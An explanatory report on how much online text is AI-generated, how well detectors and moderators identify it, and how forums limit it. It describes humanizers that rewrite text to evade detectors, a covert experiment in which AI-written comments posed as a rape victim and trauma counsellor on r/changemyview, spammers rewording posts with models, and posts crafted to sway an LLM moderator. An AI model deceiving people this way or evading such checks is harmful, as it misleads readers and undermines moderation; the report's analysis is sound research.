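Counting generated text is harder than counting topics because it requires a detector. For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that copies much of the public web about once a month. They took 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 copies made between January 2021 and July 2026. They ran the text through a free version of Pangram that scores each page from 0 (human) to 1 (generated), and counted any page that scored 0.2 or more.

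In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages showed signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing, but many of the other pages are older than ChatGPT. Among pages published since its release, the share was 35%. That figure seems more relevant to someone reading new posts, but it rests on much less data. According to Pew Research Center, only 10–15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, so at most about 1,500 of the 10,000 pages could be included. Those pages also aren't a random selection. If content farms, which publish articles in bulk to attract search traffic, date their pages more reliably than hobbyists do, the 35% is too high for the web as a whole.

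The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, nearly all of which must be mistakes. If it still makes mistakes at that rate, the 10% figure should be closer to 9%. The researchers also ran 62,370 pages through Pangram's commercial model, which agreed with the free one in 96% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Together, these figures imply that chance alone would produce agreement in about 90% of cases, because most pages are human-written. Both models also come from the same company, so they may share some mistakes. The trend is much more reliable than the classification of any single page.

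Generated text is unevenly spread. In samples from early 2026, Pew Research Center found it on about 9% of .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages and 1% of pages belonging to American universities or government bodies. The samples probably underrepresent sites that require a login or payment.

Other studies get different figures mainly because they sample different things. FlowingData's *Estimating how much text on the internet is generated* (2026) describes a study of websites newly published between 2022 and mid-2025. By mid-2025, detectors classified about 35% of new sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* finds that 50% of new articles are mainly AI-generated, a share that has barely changed since early 2025. People publish articles to attract search traffic, which would explain why articles have the highest share.

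None of these studies measures forums separately. People often say that about 5% of text on Reddit and Wikipedia is AI-generated, compared with about 40% on LinkedIn. Gilbert (2026), who studies online communities and helps moderate the subreddit AskHistorians, uses these figures in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* to argue that volunteer moderators keep their sites human.

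Her figures for Reddit and LinkedIn match those on a web page by GPTZero, a company that sells a detector. The page lists 4.8% of texts on Reddit and 39.5% on LinkedIn as AI-generated, from a running total of nearly three million texts. GPTZero doesn't explain there how it chose the texts. On the same page, it advertises a browser extension and shows a countdown to the date when the whole internet will be AI-generated if current growth continues, about five and a half years away. Her Wikipedia figure comes from an October 2024 report in Wikipedia's own newsletter, so it was almost two years old when she quoted it.

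Pangram has better evidence on social media, although it too has a product to sell. In July 2026, it published a report based on results that users of its browser extension agreed to share for posts they scrolled past. The data covers 1,002,627 posts on five platforms, according to PPC Land's *LinkedIn carries 62% of flagged AI content, Pangram data shows*. The sample includes only posts that people saw, so it leaves out spam pages that nobody visits. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* reports that about 41% of LinkedIn posts over 250 words were fully AI-generated, compared with roughly one in ten long posts on Reddit.

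This figure covers only long posts, so it doesn't confirm the 40% figure for LinkedIn. *As social networks fill up with AI slop* quotes the report's rate for posts of all lengths across all five platforms as 13.8%. LinkedIn accounted for a third of the posts and 62% of the AI-generated ones, according to ThePrint. That implies a rate of about 26% for LinkedIn and 8% for the other four platforms together. These rates exclude posts under 50 words, which the extension ignores.

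| Source | What it sampled | Share generated or AI-assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | English-language web pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | Dated pages published since ChatGPT | 35% |
| FlowingData | New websites, mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New articles | 50% (mainly generated) |
| GPTZero | Reddit texts, selection unexplained | 4.8% |
| 404 Media | Long Reddit posts that users saw | About 10% |
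| GPTZero | LinkedIn texts, selection unexplained | 39.5% |
| 404 Media | Long LinkedIn posts that users saw | 41% (fully generated) |

People who install a detector may differ from other readers. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, argues that they dislike generated text and block accounts that post it, so the true rates are higher than the measured ones. That is plausible, but people who already suspect their feeds are full of generated text may also be more likely to install the extension, which would make the measured rates too high.

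On Reddit, posts that start a discussion contained generated text much more often than the replies under them, which were 98% human in Pangram's data, according to The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*. Those posts made up only about a quarter of the Reddit sample, so an overall average understates how often they contain generated text. They are also the posts that voters rank and newcomers read first.

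Gilbert may be right that moderators explain some of the difference between Reddit and LinkedIn. AskHistorians removes generated answers, so counts of what remains exclude them, just as counts of Hacker News stories exclude dead ones. But the sites differ in other ways. LinkedIn built AI writing tools into its posting page, and its members post under their real names to impress employers and customers. Pangram thinks people are more willing to have AI write for them in professional settings than on casual, anonymous sites. Reddit might therefore have less generated text than LinkedIn even without moderators.

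### People who stop posting

A site can also lose the people who used to write for it. Stack Overflow's long decline became much steeper after ChatGPT's release. In *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that new questions fell by 76.5% in about two years, to 25,566 in December 2024. They argue that AI sped up the decline but was not its only cause.

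Some people leave a site because a chatbot now answers their questions, and others leave because generated posts have made the site worse. Both show up as the same drop in activity, but they call for different responses. Banning generated text might bring back people who are tired of reading it, but it wouldn't bring back programmers who now get answers in seconds without visiting the site.

Most of the evidence suggests that question-and-answer sites lost activity more because people turned to chatbots than because generated answers drove them away. A study by Burtch and colleagues, cited by Pang and colleagues, found that after ChatGPT's release daily visits to Stack Overflow fell by 12% and new questions by more than 10%. Discussion groups on Reddit with stronger social ties held up better. This is roughly what one would expect if people were leaving because a chatbot could replace the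 site, since chatbots can fix programming errors but can't replace the people members know there. Stack Overflow's early ban can't have caught every generated answer, but it is hard to believe that they drove away most of the people who stopped asking.

Data on questions, though, only cover the people who ask them. The unpaid experts who answer may leave because there are fewer interesting questions, or because they no longer trust the company. Pang and colleagues describe a moderators' strike in 2023 over unclear AI policies, complaints from users whose answers had been wrongly deleted, and protests in 2024 over a deal that gave OpenAI access to the site's data. Someone who quit over that deal left because of AI, but not because of a chatbot's answers or generated posts.

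Pang and colleagues also surveyed 217 people and interviewed 11. Participants increasingly used AI because it was convenient, but still went to communities with complicated or ambiguous questions, or when they needed to trust the answer. This suggests that the questions people still post may be harder on average than the ones they now take to AI. The study is weak evidence about why people leave these communities, because the researchers interviewed current users and recruited many participants through Reddit and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. People who had given up on such sites were unlikely to see the invitation.

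Gilbert gives the clearest account of AI driving members away. She has seen people withdraw from AskHistorians because someone wrongly accused them of using AI, not because of generated posts. The accused are often real experts, and one was a famous historian who had taken part for years. People learning English and people with disabilities are accused more often than others. The moderators delete public accusations but sometimes make the same mistake and ban a real person.

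She offers no count, and one subreddit with unusually strict standards may not be typical. Still, her account suggests that slop may not be the only reason members leave. Some may be tired of generated posts, but efforts to root out those posts may also drive away people whose own writing is mistaken for AI output. Researchers might learn which loss is larger by comparing similar subreddits before and after a ban, provided they also tracked how strictly moderators enforced it.

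### Whether the posts are worse

None of the counts measures quality directly. A detector estimates whether a text was AI-generated, and the share of posts that never get a second point depends on how many people saw them. The closest thing to a quality measure is in the study that FlowingData describes, which found that new websites became less varied in meaning and more positive in tone as generated text spread. That may well make the web worse to read, but the finding is about whole websites, and a forum's voters might vote down the texts that caused the change.

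In a direct test, readers would see a random selection of old and new posts, including dead ones, without dates or scores, and say which were worth their time. A good post from 2021 may look stale in 2026, so the test would have to account for that. The readers would also need to know each subject, because the posts that worry moderators most are polished ones that look fine to non-experts.

Without such a test, whether quality has risen or fallen depends on how one defines it, because the number of good posts can rise while their share falls. Show HN has grown so much since late 2022 that even if the share of projects worth opening had dropped by four-fifths, there would still be slightly more of them per month than there were then.

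## Whether generated text can be identified

A ban or an authorship label only works if someone can tell generated text from human writing. The best detectors now do this very well for passages of several hundred words written by a model alone. They do worse on short comments and on text that a person and a model wrote together, both of which are common on forums.

### How detectors work

A model asked for the same essay twice will write different sentences in much the same style. lcamtuf, who ran the detector Pangram on Hacker News's top stories, argues that this similarity is enough for a detector to work. Each of a model's mannerisms also appears in human writing, but hardly anyone uses the same combination.

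*Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) describes three methods. One of them, Pangram, is a trained classifier, a program that is given many texts labelled "human" or "AI" and adjusts itself until it can separate the two groups. Its developers also look for texts that are hard for it to classify and train it on more texts like them.

Other detectors measure how predictable the words are. Models tend to produce likely words, so their text is more predictable than most human writing. A third method makes small changes to a text and checks whether a language model assigns the original a higher probability than the altered versions.

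Most detectors produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a text counts as generated. With a higher threshold, a detector wrongly flags fewer human texts but misses more generated ones.

### Tests on longer texts

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020, from novels to restaurant reviews, and had four models write matching ones. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages as AI-generated and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the generated ones, depending on the model. GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.7% of the human passages, and RoBERTa, an older open-source detector, wrongly flagged 95%. GPTZero objects in *AI Research* that the study used the wrong field of its detector's output, and reports 99.5% accuracy for GPTZero and 99.1% for Pangram in its own re-run.

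The research group Epoch AI tested the versions of three detectors available in June 2026 on 495 passages by 99 well-known authors. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the passages as AI-generated, while Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. All three caught nearly everything that models wrote from a simple prompt. But when Epoch AI showed a model five passages by an author and asked it to imitate the style, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of the results. Pangram missed 4% of the imitation blog posts and 25% of the imitation scientific writing.

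The newest and largest test is *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, December 2026). It found that Pangram 4.1 caught 97% of fully generated texts and flagged none of 9,687 human ones as AI-generated. The true false positive rate for texts like these is therefore probably below about 0.03%. One of the researchers works for Pangram.

General-purpose models now do as well as Pangram. Gemini 4 Carbon also caught 97% of the generated texts and wrongly marked one human text. In 2024, GPT-4o correctly identified who had written the prose only 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. A moderator who asks a chatbot whether a post is generated will therefore get a far more reliable answer today than two years ago, if the chatbot runs on one of the best models.

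These models can also identify individual authors. Given only a single comment, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right username for 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. A tool that helps moderators find generated posts could therefore expose members who post under a second, anonymous account.

Detection is less accurate for some kinds of writing. According to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 caught 71% of generated texts in a set of non-English samples. In *SnapJudge* (2026), it caught only 32% of AI-written mathematical proofs when given text extracted from PDFs.

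### Short comments

A detector has less evidence to go on in a short text. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, worked out what happens when someone sets a threshold using long passages and applies it to short ones. They considered detectors that average a score over all the tokens (words or parts of words) in a text. Averages over a few tokens vary more, just as ten coin tosses often stray further from half heads than a thousand do. If human writing has the same average score at every length, then:

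false positive rate = 1 − Φ(z × √(n ÷ n₀))

Here n₀ is the length used to set the threshold, n is the length of the new text, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For a 1% false positive rate at length n₀, z is about 2.33. If the new text is a quarter as long, the square root is one half, so the cut-off falls to about 1.16 and the false positive rate rises to 12%.

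Some real detectors depart from this formula. Janga and Zhan set a threshold at which Binoculars, an open-source detector, should have wrongly flagged 5% of 200-token human passages as AI-generated. At the same threshold, it flagged 29% of ten-token human passages. A simpler detector wrongly flagged only about 1% at that length, because its scores for human text also shifted as passages got shorter.

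Using a separate threshold for each passage length kept false positives near 5%, but even at 200 tokens (about 150 words), the best of the three detectors caught only 59% of generated passages. Janga and Zhan recommend that detectors return "not enough text" when they can't do better than this.

Commercial detectors handle short text better. On passages under 50 words, Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram wrongly labeled 1.9% of human-written Amazon reviews and 2.5% of restaurant reviews as AI-generated, but no blog passages. These figures come from only about 160 passages. GPTZero missed up to 14% of the AI-generated blog passages, depending on the model that generated them.

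Full-length forum posts seem easier to identify. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero correctly identified 200 human texts and 200 generated ones, including imitation Reddit posts. But *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) scored 223,775 real comments with an open-source detector that could reliably recognise only GPT-4o's comments, so a count made with it could miss most comments written by other models.

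### Text that people write with a model

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, asked Gemini to refine the summaries of 642 published papers. Among papers from 2013 to 2015, the AI detectors Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the original summaries. After refinement, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%.

Karr and colleagues treat these results as a risk to honest authors who use a model within the rules. Their prompt asked for better prose and at least some changes, so Gemini may have done much more than fix the grammar. Whether marking such a text is a mistake also depends on the site's rules. Hacker News bars AI-edited comments, so the detector would have been right there, but SocArXiv allows copy-editing with disclosure.

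The detectors also marked 15% and 9% of the unrefined summaries from 2023 to 2025. Pangram marked 27% of those in theology but only 2% in chemistry. It seems more likely that some of the recent authors had used a model than that the marks resulted from long and academic words, which Karr and colleagues link to high scores. Theologians presumably used such words in 2013 too, yet Pangram marked none of the older summaries.

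The researchers then ran the texts through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to evade detectors. After that, Pangram and GPTZero flagged fewer than 4% of the AI-refined and AI-written summaries. An author who openly used a model to polish a text was therefore much more likely to be flagged than one who tried to hide it. The result may depend on the humanizer, since Jabarian and Imas found that a different one hardly affected Pangram.

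Detector results between "human" and "AI" need extra caution. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that Pangram and GPTZero rarely labeled human essays "AI", but that false positives rose sharply when "mixed" results also counted as AI use. The EA Forum turns Pangram's scores into labels, so "Partly AI-written" there is probably weaker evidence of AI use than "~Entirely AI Written".

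Brad West objected to those labels because an author could accept a model's false findings, retell them in their own words and get no label. Desai and colleagues asked models to judge who had come up with a text's ideas and who had written its prose. On a small set of stories that people had written from a model's ideas, Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas to AI in 98% of cases, but Gemini 4 Argon did so in 30%. These were ideas for stories rather than research findings, so it isn't clear that Fable 5.2 would do as well on West's example.

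### Second-language writers

Detectors have a reputation for bias against people who write in a second language, largely because of a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that seven detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of essays from an English test for non-native speakers as AI-generated. The detectors made almost no mistakes on essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. The misjudged essays used more predictable words, which is common among writers with smaller vocabularies. When ChatGPT made the essays' vocabulary more sophisticated, the detectors flagged fewer of them.

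Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 openly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native researchers had written before ChatGPT. False positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. On versions of the same manuscripts that human editors had polished, one detector's rate rose from 25% to 32% and another's fell from 17% to 8%. Human editing alone can therefore change a detector's false positive rate in either direction.

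None of the 13 was Pangram or GPTZero, and the study had no comparison group of native speakers. It shows that bad detectors are still in use, but not that every detector has this bias. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that the company Turnitin found a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words. Most forum comments are shorter than that, so second-language writers have the most reason to worry there.

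### Why the share of generated posts matters

Suppose a detector catches 90% of generated posts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. How much a moderator can trust its flags depends on the share of posts that are generated.

| Out of 10,000 posts | 5% are generated | 40% are generated |
|---|---|---|
| Generated posts marked | 450 | 3,600 |
| Human posts marked | 95 | 60 |
| Share of marked posts that are generated | 83% | 98% |

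If a site where 5% of posts are generated removed everything the detector marked, about one in six of the removed posts would have been written by a person. That share would be smaller on a site where 40% are generated, even though the detector is just as accurate there, because there would be more generated posts to catch and fewer human posts to mark by mistake.

Better detectors wrongly mark far fewer human posts. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* gives a false positive rate of 0.01% for questions and answers on social media. At that rate, with 97% detection, a site with 10,000 posts, 5% of them generated, would correctly mark 485 generated posts and wrongly mark about one human post. With the same number and mix of 200-token comments, Binoculars, at 59% detection and 5% false positives, would mark 295 generated comments and 475 human ones, so most of the comments it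 marked would be human.

Mistakes also add up for people who post often. If mistakes are random and the false positive rate is 1%, someone who writes 100 posts has a 63% chance of having at least one wrongly marked (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the mistakes depend on writing style, the detector may wrongly mark the same person's posts repeatedly.

Estimating the share of AI-generated posts is easier than identifying individual ones, because researchers can correct for known error rates. In the 5% example, the detector marks 5.45% of all posts. Subtracting the 1% false positive rate and dividing by the difference between the detection rate and the false positive rate gives the true share: (5.45 − 1) ÷ (90 − 1) = 5%. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* makes this kind of correction. The correction doesn't show which pages the detector got wrong, so it can't help a moderator decide whether to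 remove a particular post.

The two Pangram models that Bestvater and colleagues compared show the same difference between totals and single cases. The formula for kappa explains how they could agree on 96% of pages and still score only 0.61:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose the two models each mark 5.5% of pages as generated. If they chose those pages at random, they would still agree on about 90% of all pages, with 89% unmarked by both and 0.3% marked by both. Their actual agreement was about 6 percentage points higher, out of a possible 10.

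If the two models disagree on 4% of pages, each marks about 2% as AI-generated that the other doesn't, and both mark another 3.5%. So when one model marks a page, the other agrees only about 64% of the time. Their 96% overall agreement comes mostly from human-written pages that neither marked.

Two detectors are less likely to agree by chance when half the texts are generated than when few are. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had marked as AI-generated. The detectors agreed on 88% of the articles, where chance would have produced 50% agreement. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was therefore 0.76.

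### Moderators and practised readers

In the summer of 2023, moderators mostly had to rely on their own judgement. For *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2025) interviewed 15 moderators of Reddit communities that restricted AI. Twelve looked for telltale phrases or patterns, and six checked the poster's account for signs such as a sudden change in style. Others noticed false claims or a tone that didn't suit the subreddit.

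Six of the 15 moderators pasted posts into AI detectors, though they knew the tools were unreliable. A moderator of r/WritingPrompts, a subreddit for fiction, said that one tool had flagged every poem as AI. Most of the 15 were confident in their own methods and seemed unaware that those methods might be biased. Their confidence is poor evidence that they were accurate, because moderators rarely find out whether they were right.

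Experiments in which the source of each text is known show that some people are very good at identifying generated text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid readers to judge non-fiction articles, half of them generated. Four people who rarely or never used models for writing marked 57% of the generated articles and 52% of the human ones as AI, about the same as guessing. They still rated their confidence at 4 out of 5.

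Five readers who often used models for writing did far better than inexperienced readers. Their majority vote was wrong about only one of 300 articles, even though some had been paraphrased or run through a humanizer. The inexperienced readers suspected any fancy word, while the experienced ones knew which words models overused.

Individual experts were less reliable than the group. One caught 59% of the generated articles and missed nearly all of those by the newest model in the test. Another mistook 12% of the human-written articles for generated ones. The articles were longer than most comments, and the models date from 2024.

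Based on the readers' pay, each judgement took about four to eight minutes, so a panel of five spent a combined 20 to 40 minutes on each article. That may be reasonable for a disputed ban, but a volunteer team could not do it for every new post.

### Four months on r/changemyview

On the subreddit r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The subreddit's rules forbid undisclosed AI-generated comments. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted such comments from dozens of accounts to test how persuasive a model could be (Willison, 2025, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*).

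The accounts posted more than a thousand comments, according to 404 Media's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*. Some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers read every comment before posting it, but only to check that it wasn't harmful.

The moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers (Ho, 2025). The moderators then told members in late April, when the earliest comments were about five months old. Some members may have suspected particular comments, but nobody seems to have uncovered the experiment. Lloyd and colleagues interviewed two of the subreddit's moderators in 2023 and recorded both as having a low level of concern about AI.

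The experiment shows that generated comments can pass as human-written for months on a carefully moderated forum when readers have no reason to suspect them. It didn't test detectors, since there is no sign that anyone ran the comments through one. The researchers argued that the subject's importance justified breaking the rules, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning.

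### Em dashes on Hacker News

Many readers treat the em dash, which models often use, as a sign of generated text. Marginalia's *New accounts on HN 10x more likely to use EM-dashes* (February 2026) compared about 700 comments from new Hacker News accounts with about 700 recent comments from the whole site, most of them presumably from established members. Em dashes, arrows and similar symbols appeared in 17.47% of the new accounts' comments and 1.83% of the others.

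A gap this large is almost certainly not due to chance, and generated comments are a plausible explanation. New accounts also mentioned AI more often, in 18.67% of comments compared with 11.8%. But the study didn't establish who or what wrote any of the comments. Newcomers may differ from older members in other ways, such as how many of them use grammar checkers or phones that insert em dashes automatically.

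Even if bots explain the whole gap, the symbol is weak evidence about any one person. Suppose established members write 20 comments for every one from a new account. Out of 2,100 comments, 100 would come from new accounts, and about 17 of those would contain one of the symbols. About 37 of the 2,000 comments from established members would too. More than two-thirds of the comments with a symbol would then come from established members, even though they rarely use them.

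The sign also misses a lot of generated text. More than four in five comments from new accounts had none of these symbols, and anyone can tell a model to leave them out.

### False accusations

In May 2026, people accused a writer of using AI for a story that went on to win the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. The magazine Granta, which had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it, and many people mocked the magazine for asking. Desai and colleagues, who recount the case, think Granta asked only a few months too early, because the newest models can answer such questions well. The accusation of misconduct failed, but the writer had already had to face it in public.

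Forum members often accuse each other of posting AI-generated text. A moderator of r/politics told Lloyd and colleagues that the mere possibility of generated comments leads to such accusations, which the moderator regarded as a form of incivility. Autistic writers may be at particular risk of having their writing mistaken for AI output, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, though the evidence so far is anecdotal.

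Hacker News's moderator, dang, says that models and readers adapt to each other. Once readers learn to spot a sign of generated text, people who want to pass such text off as human can remove it, and readers have to look for something else. In the experiment by Russell and colleagues, the experienced readers had relied heavily on overused words. When they read text from a newer model, they paid more attention to signs of human writing, such as repeating the plain word "says".

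Human writers adapt too. Some Hacker News members have given up em dashes after years of use because they fear being mistaken for bots. This makes the remaining em dashes look more suspicious, even though the people who still use them haven't changed how they write.

Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision histories and the author's own explanation before punishing anyone. Forum moderators rarely have the drafts, but they can ask questions. A moderator from r/changemyview said in 2023 that the team always tried to talk to the user, and one from r/explainlikeimfive said they might watch an account for a while before banning it. Both take longer than running a detector, and a user intent on deceiving moderators can paste their questions into a model.

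## Whether flags, limits and automated removal hold back the volume

Sites can hold back posts without determining whether AI wrote them. They can make new members wait before posting, slow down people who post a lot, filter out spam and let readers flag posts that break the rules. Moderators handle the rest, including complaints from people whose posts were mistakenly removed.

### Making newcomers wait

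In early March 2026, a thread asking Hacker News to restrict posting by new accounts had more than 600 upvotes, according to Key Discussions' *Hacker News moves toward restricting Show HN posts* (2026). The moderators restricted only Show HN, and told newer accounts to get to know the community before posting there. When a member asked why votes weren't enough, the moderator dang agreed that there were too many Show HN posts for people to process, so good ones got lost.

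The number of Show HN posts dipped that month. Krebs reports that dang linked the dip to the new restriction. The restriction probably had some effect, since it works by refusing posts, but the timing is the only evidence. anythingworks, in *Show HN submissions have tripled since 2023*, counted 3,315 posts in December 2025, and Cnops counted about 4,800 in January, so some of the fall may just have been the end of a spike.

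The dip also doesn't show that people gave up posting. When a newcomer complained about the restriction in June, someone suggested posting the same link without the Show HN label, which would lower the Show HN count but take up as much room in the new queue. Others may have waited until their accounts qualified, which would only move their posts to a later month. beekthos's monthly figure for 2026 was still five times that of late 2022. A better test would be whether the remaining posts got more votes and comments each, as they should have if crowding was the problem.

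The limit also affects honest newcomers. cskilbeck, who complained in June in *We're temporarily restricting Show HNs because of an influx*, had spent 20 minutes writing a post before finding out about it. Someone replied that the account was less than an hour old. That is a fair answer to someone passing through, but not to mparas, who had followed the site for a long time and created an account to ask for feedback on a project. The software can't distinguish a long-time reader who never needed an account from someone who found the site that morning. Someone replied that the bar was low, but wished they had a better idea for such cases.

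dang mentioned the idea of a review queue, where experienced members would help newcomers improve their Show HN posts. This would treat mparas much better, but it would move the work from newcomers to members. Reviewing 1,000 posts a month at ten minutes each would take members about 170 hours.

Many subreddits require a minimum account age or a minimum amount of karma, the points that members earn from other people's votes. Reddit calls these thresholds "invisible barriers" and wants communities to rely on them less, according to Social Media Today's *Reddit expands test of moderation tools* (2026). But Ray and Scott point out in *Reddit mods* that the thresholds also stop people who open a new account to get around a ban. A community can't lower them for genuine newcomers without also lowering them for ban evaders, unless it has another way to tell the two apart.

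Limits on account age don't stop spam from old accounts. In *Is this forum under attack, or is discourse compromized?*, members of a forum for the programming language Rust discussed a burst of bot posts that all seemed to come from new accounts, so temporarily restricting registrations made sense. But one member said the Arch Linux forums had been getting spam from old accounts that spammers had gained control of.

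In October 2026, the open source community on Reddit banned AI projects and set requirements for a project's age, number of contributors and existing audience, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Reddit's open-source AI ban is punishing the independent developers*. Zorz (2026), in *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them*, reports that the rules shut out solo maintainers and people who don't speak English. Moderators can check these requirements much faster than they can review code, but someone who has maintained a useful program alone for ten years fails them. The moderators soon promised to revisit the rules.

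### Slowing down frequent posters

Hacker News also limits how often some accounts can post. In 2023, dang explained that the moderators do this to people who post too many low-quality comments too quickly or get involved in flamewars. One member, who had to wait over an hour, wondered whether the moderators disliked his opinions. He suggested requiring people to type that they weren't angry before posting, which a model could easily do.

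Reddit began testing a limit on repeated posts in October 2026. People who post "substantially similar" content in too many communities see a message telling them to try again in 12 hours, according to Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026). Reddit intends the limit partly for people acting in good faith, such as a programmer who announces a new tool in every subreddit where it might be useful. Spammers can use a model to reword each copy, and how well the limit works then depends on how broadly Reddit defines "substantially similar".

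Limits on each account also work only if each person has few accounts. The University of Zurich researchers posted perhaps eight to twelve comments a day on r/changemyview, spread over dozens of accounts, so each account averaged less than one a day. Any limit strict enough to stop those accounts would also have stopped most of the subreddit's regular members.

### What Reddit's filters catch

In July 2026 Reddit announced that it was using language models to look for spam and coordinated fake behaviour, starting when someone creates an account. Its improved systems caught about 25,000 spammy posts and comments a day in the first quarter of the year, according to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026). Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* adds that Reddit blocked 23 million views of spam a day and revoked almost two million fake votes.

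Reddit also said that users were seeing 20% less spam. The Star says this was compared with the same quarter of the previous year, while Engadget says it was compared with the previous three months, which would be a much faster improvement. The figure can't include spam that Reddit never detects.

The amount caught each day looks small compared with everything else on Reddit. Reddit reports that people created 2.2 billion posts and comments in the second half of 2025. Moderators removed 81 million, and automated tools made 68.6% of those removals.

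| On Reddit | Approximate number a day |
|---|---|
| Posts and comments created, July to December 2025 | 12 million |
| Removed by moderators' automated tools, same period | 300,000 |
| Removed by moderators by hand, same period | 138,000 |
| Caught by Reddit's improved spam systems, January to March 2026 | 25,000 |

The new systems therefore caught about one post or comment in 500, and volunteers removed more than five times as many by hand. The comparison is rough because moderators also remove posts for being off-topic or badly formatted. None of these figures measures how many posts were AI-generated.

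Much of the spam that worries Reddit comes from marketers, who plant posts in the hope that chatbots will repeat them as genuine opinions. Shanzila Ahmed, whose company does this for brands, told Bloomberg that Reddit had removed some of her agency's posts. She kept publishing so that "even if it gets removed, there's new content that can get cited."

Posting in bulk and accepting that most posts will be removed makes sense when posts take little effort to write. If a filter removes 90% of a marketer's posts, the marketer needs 100 attempts to get ten past it. A person spending half an hour on each would need more than a week of full-time work, but a model can write all 100 in minutes. Removing posts holds back this kind of marketing only if the marketer also loses something harder to replace, such as an established account.

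Reddit has been trying to make accounts harder to replace. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* reports that the company was removing around 100,000 accounts a day in March 2026. Reddit also introduced labels for permitted bots and began asking for proof that a person was behind suspicious accounts, such as a passkey or a face scan on the user's own phone. Since September, its recommendations have excluded accounts that haven't responded.

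These checks show that an account has a human owner, but not that the owner writes its posts. Someone who pastes in twenty ChatGPT answers a day would pass. Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, called writing with AI "annoying" but part of how people will communicate, and the company had no plans to crack down on it, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. Individual subreddits therefore have to deal with such users themselves.

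Filters and bans failed at Digg, a link aggregator that relaunched and then shut down again in March 2026. Its chief executive said that the site had banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own tools and outside vendors, but that "none of it was enough" (9to5Mac). He also blamed the difficulty of finding a product that people wanted, so bots may not have been the whole problem (Daily Dot, *Digg shuts down rebrand*). A relaunched site is also especially vulnerable because nearly every account is new, so account age is little help in spotting bots, and there are few regulars to notice that something is wrong.

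Some moderators resort to restricting a subject. The moderators of r/biohackers, a large subreddit about supplements and do-it-yourself biology, restricted posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy after finding that companies selling them had been planting posts there, according to Mashable's *AI is fueling Reddit's spam problem* (2026). The restriction also affects people with honest questions about those treatments.

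### Giving the rules to a model

Until recently, Reddit's automated moderation relied mostly on Automod, which looks for words and patterns that moderators specify. In August 2026 Reddit announced a wider release of Rules Hub, which uses a language model to check whether a post breaks the intent of a rule. Moderators can set the tool to send such posts for review, filter them or remove them. They can also test a rule on old posts before switching it on, and read logs of the tool's decisions (Horne, 2026, *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*).

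Reddit had tested Rules Hub with more than 700 communities but said it wasn't ready to replace existing tools in larger or more complicated ones. One moderator said it could enforce only two of their subreddit's eight rules and called Automod "load bearing", according to Ray and Scott. Reddit has since improved the model so it can cover more rules. The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) reports that the company won't change how communities enforce their rules until it has tested the replacements with moderators.

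Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that better models wouldn't solve the main problem. Besides applying rules, moderators discuss difficult cases, hear appeals and change the rules as the community changes. If a model decides the cases, moderators get less practice and gradually lose the knowledge they need to write good rules. They may also start wording rules to suit the model, so that a community's standards shift whenever its developer releases a new version.

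Neumann and colleagues also doubt that a written rule can fully control a model. The developer's instructions to the model take priority over the community's, and a post can contain text designed to influence the verdict. If moderators keep their exact instructions secret to make them harder to evade, members can't know exactly which rules apply to them. A model also can't take responsibility for a mistake. They conclude that people should make the decisions and models should only assist them.

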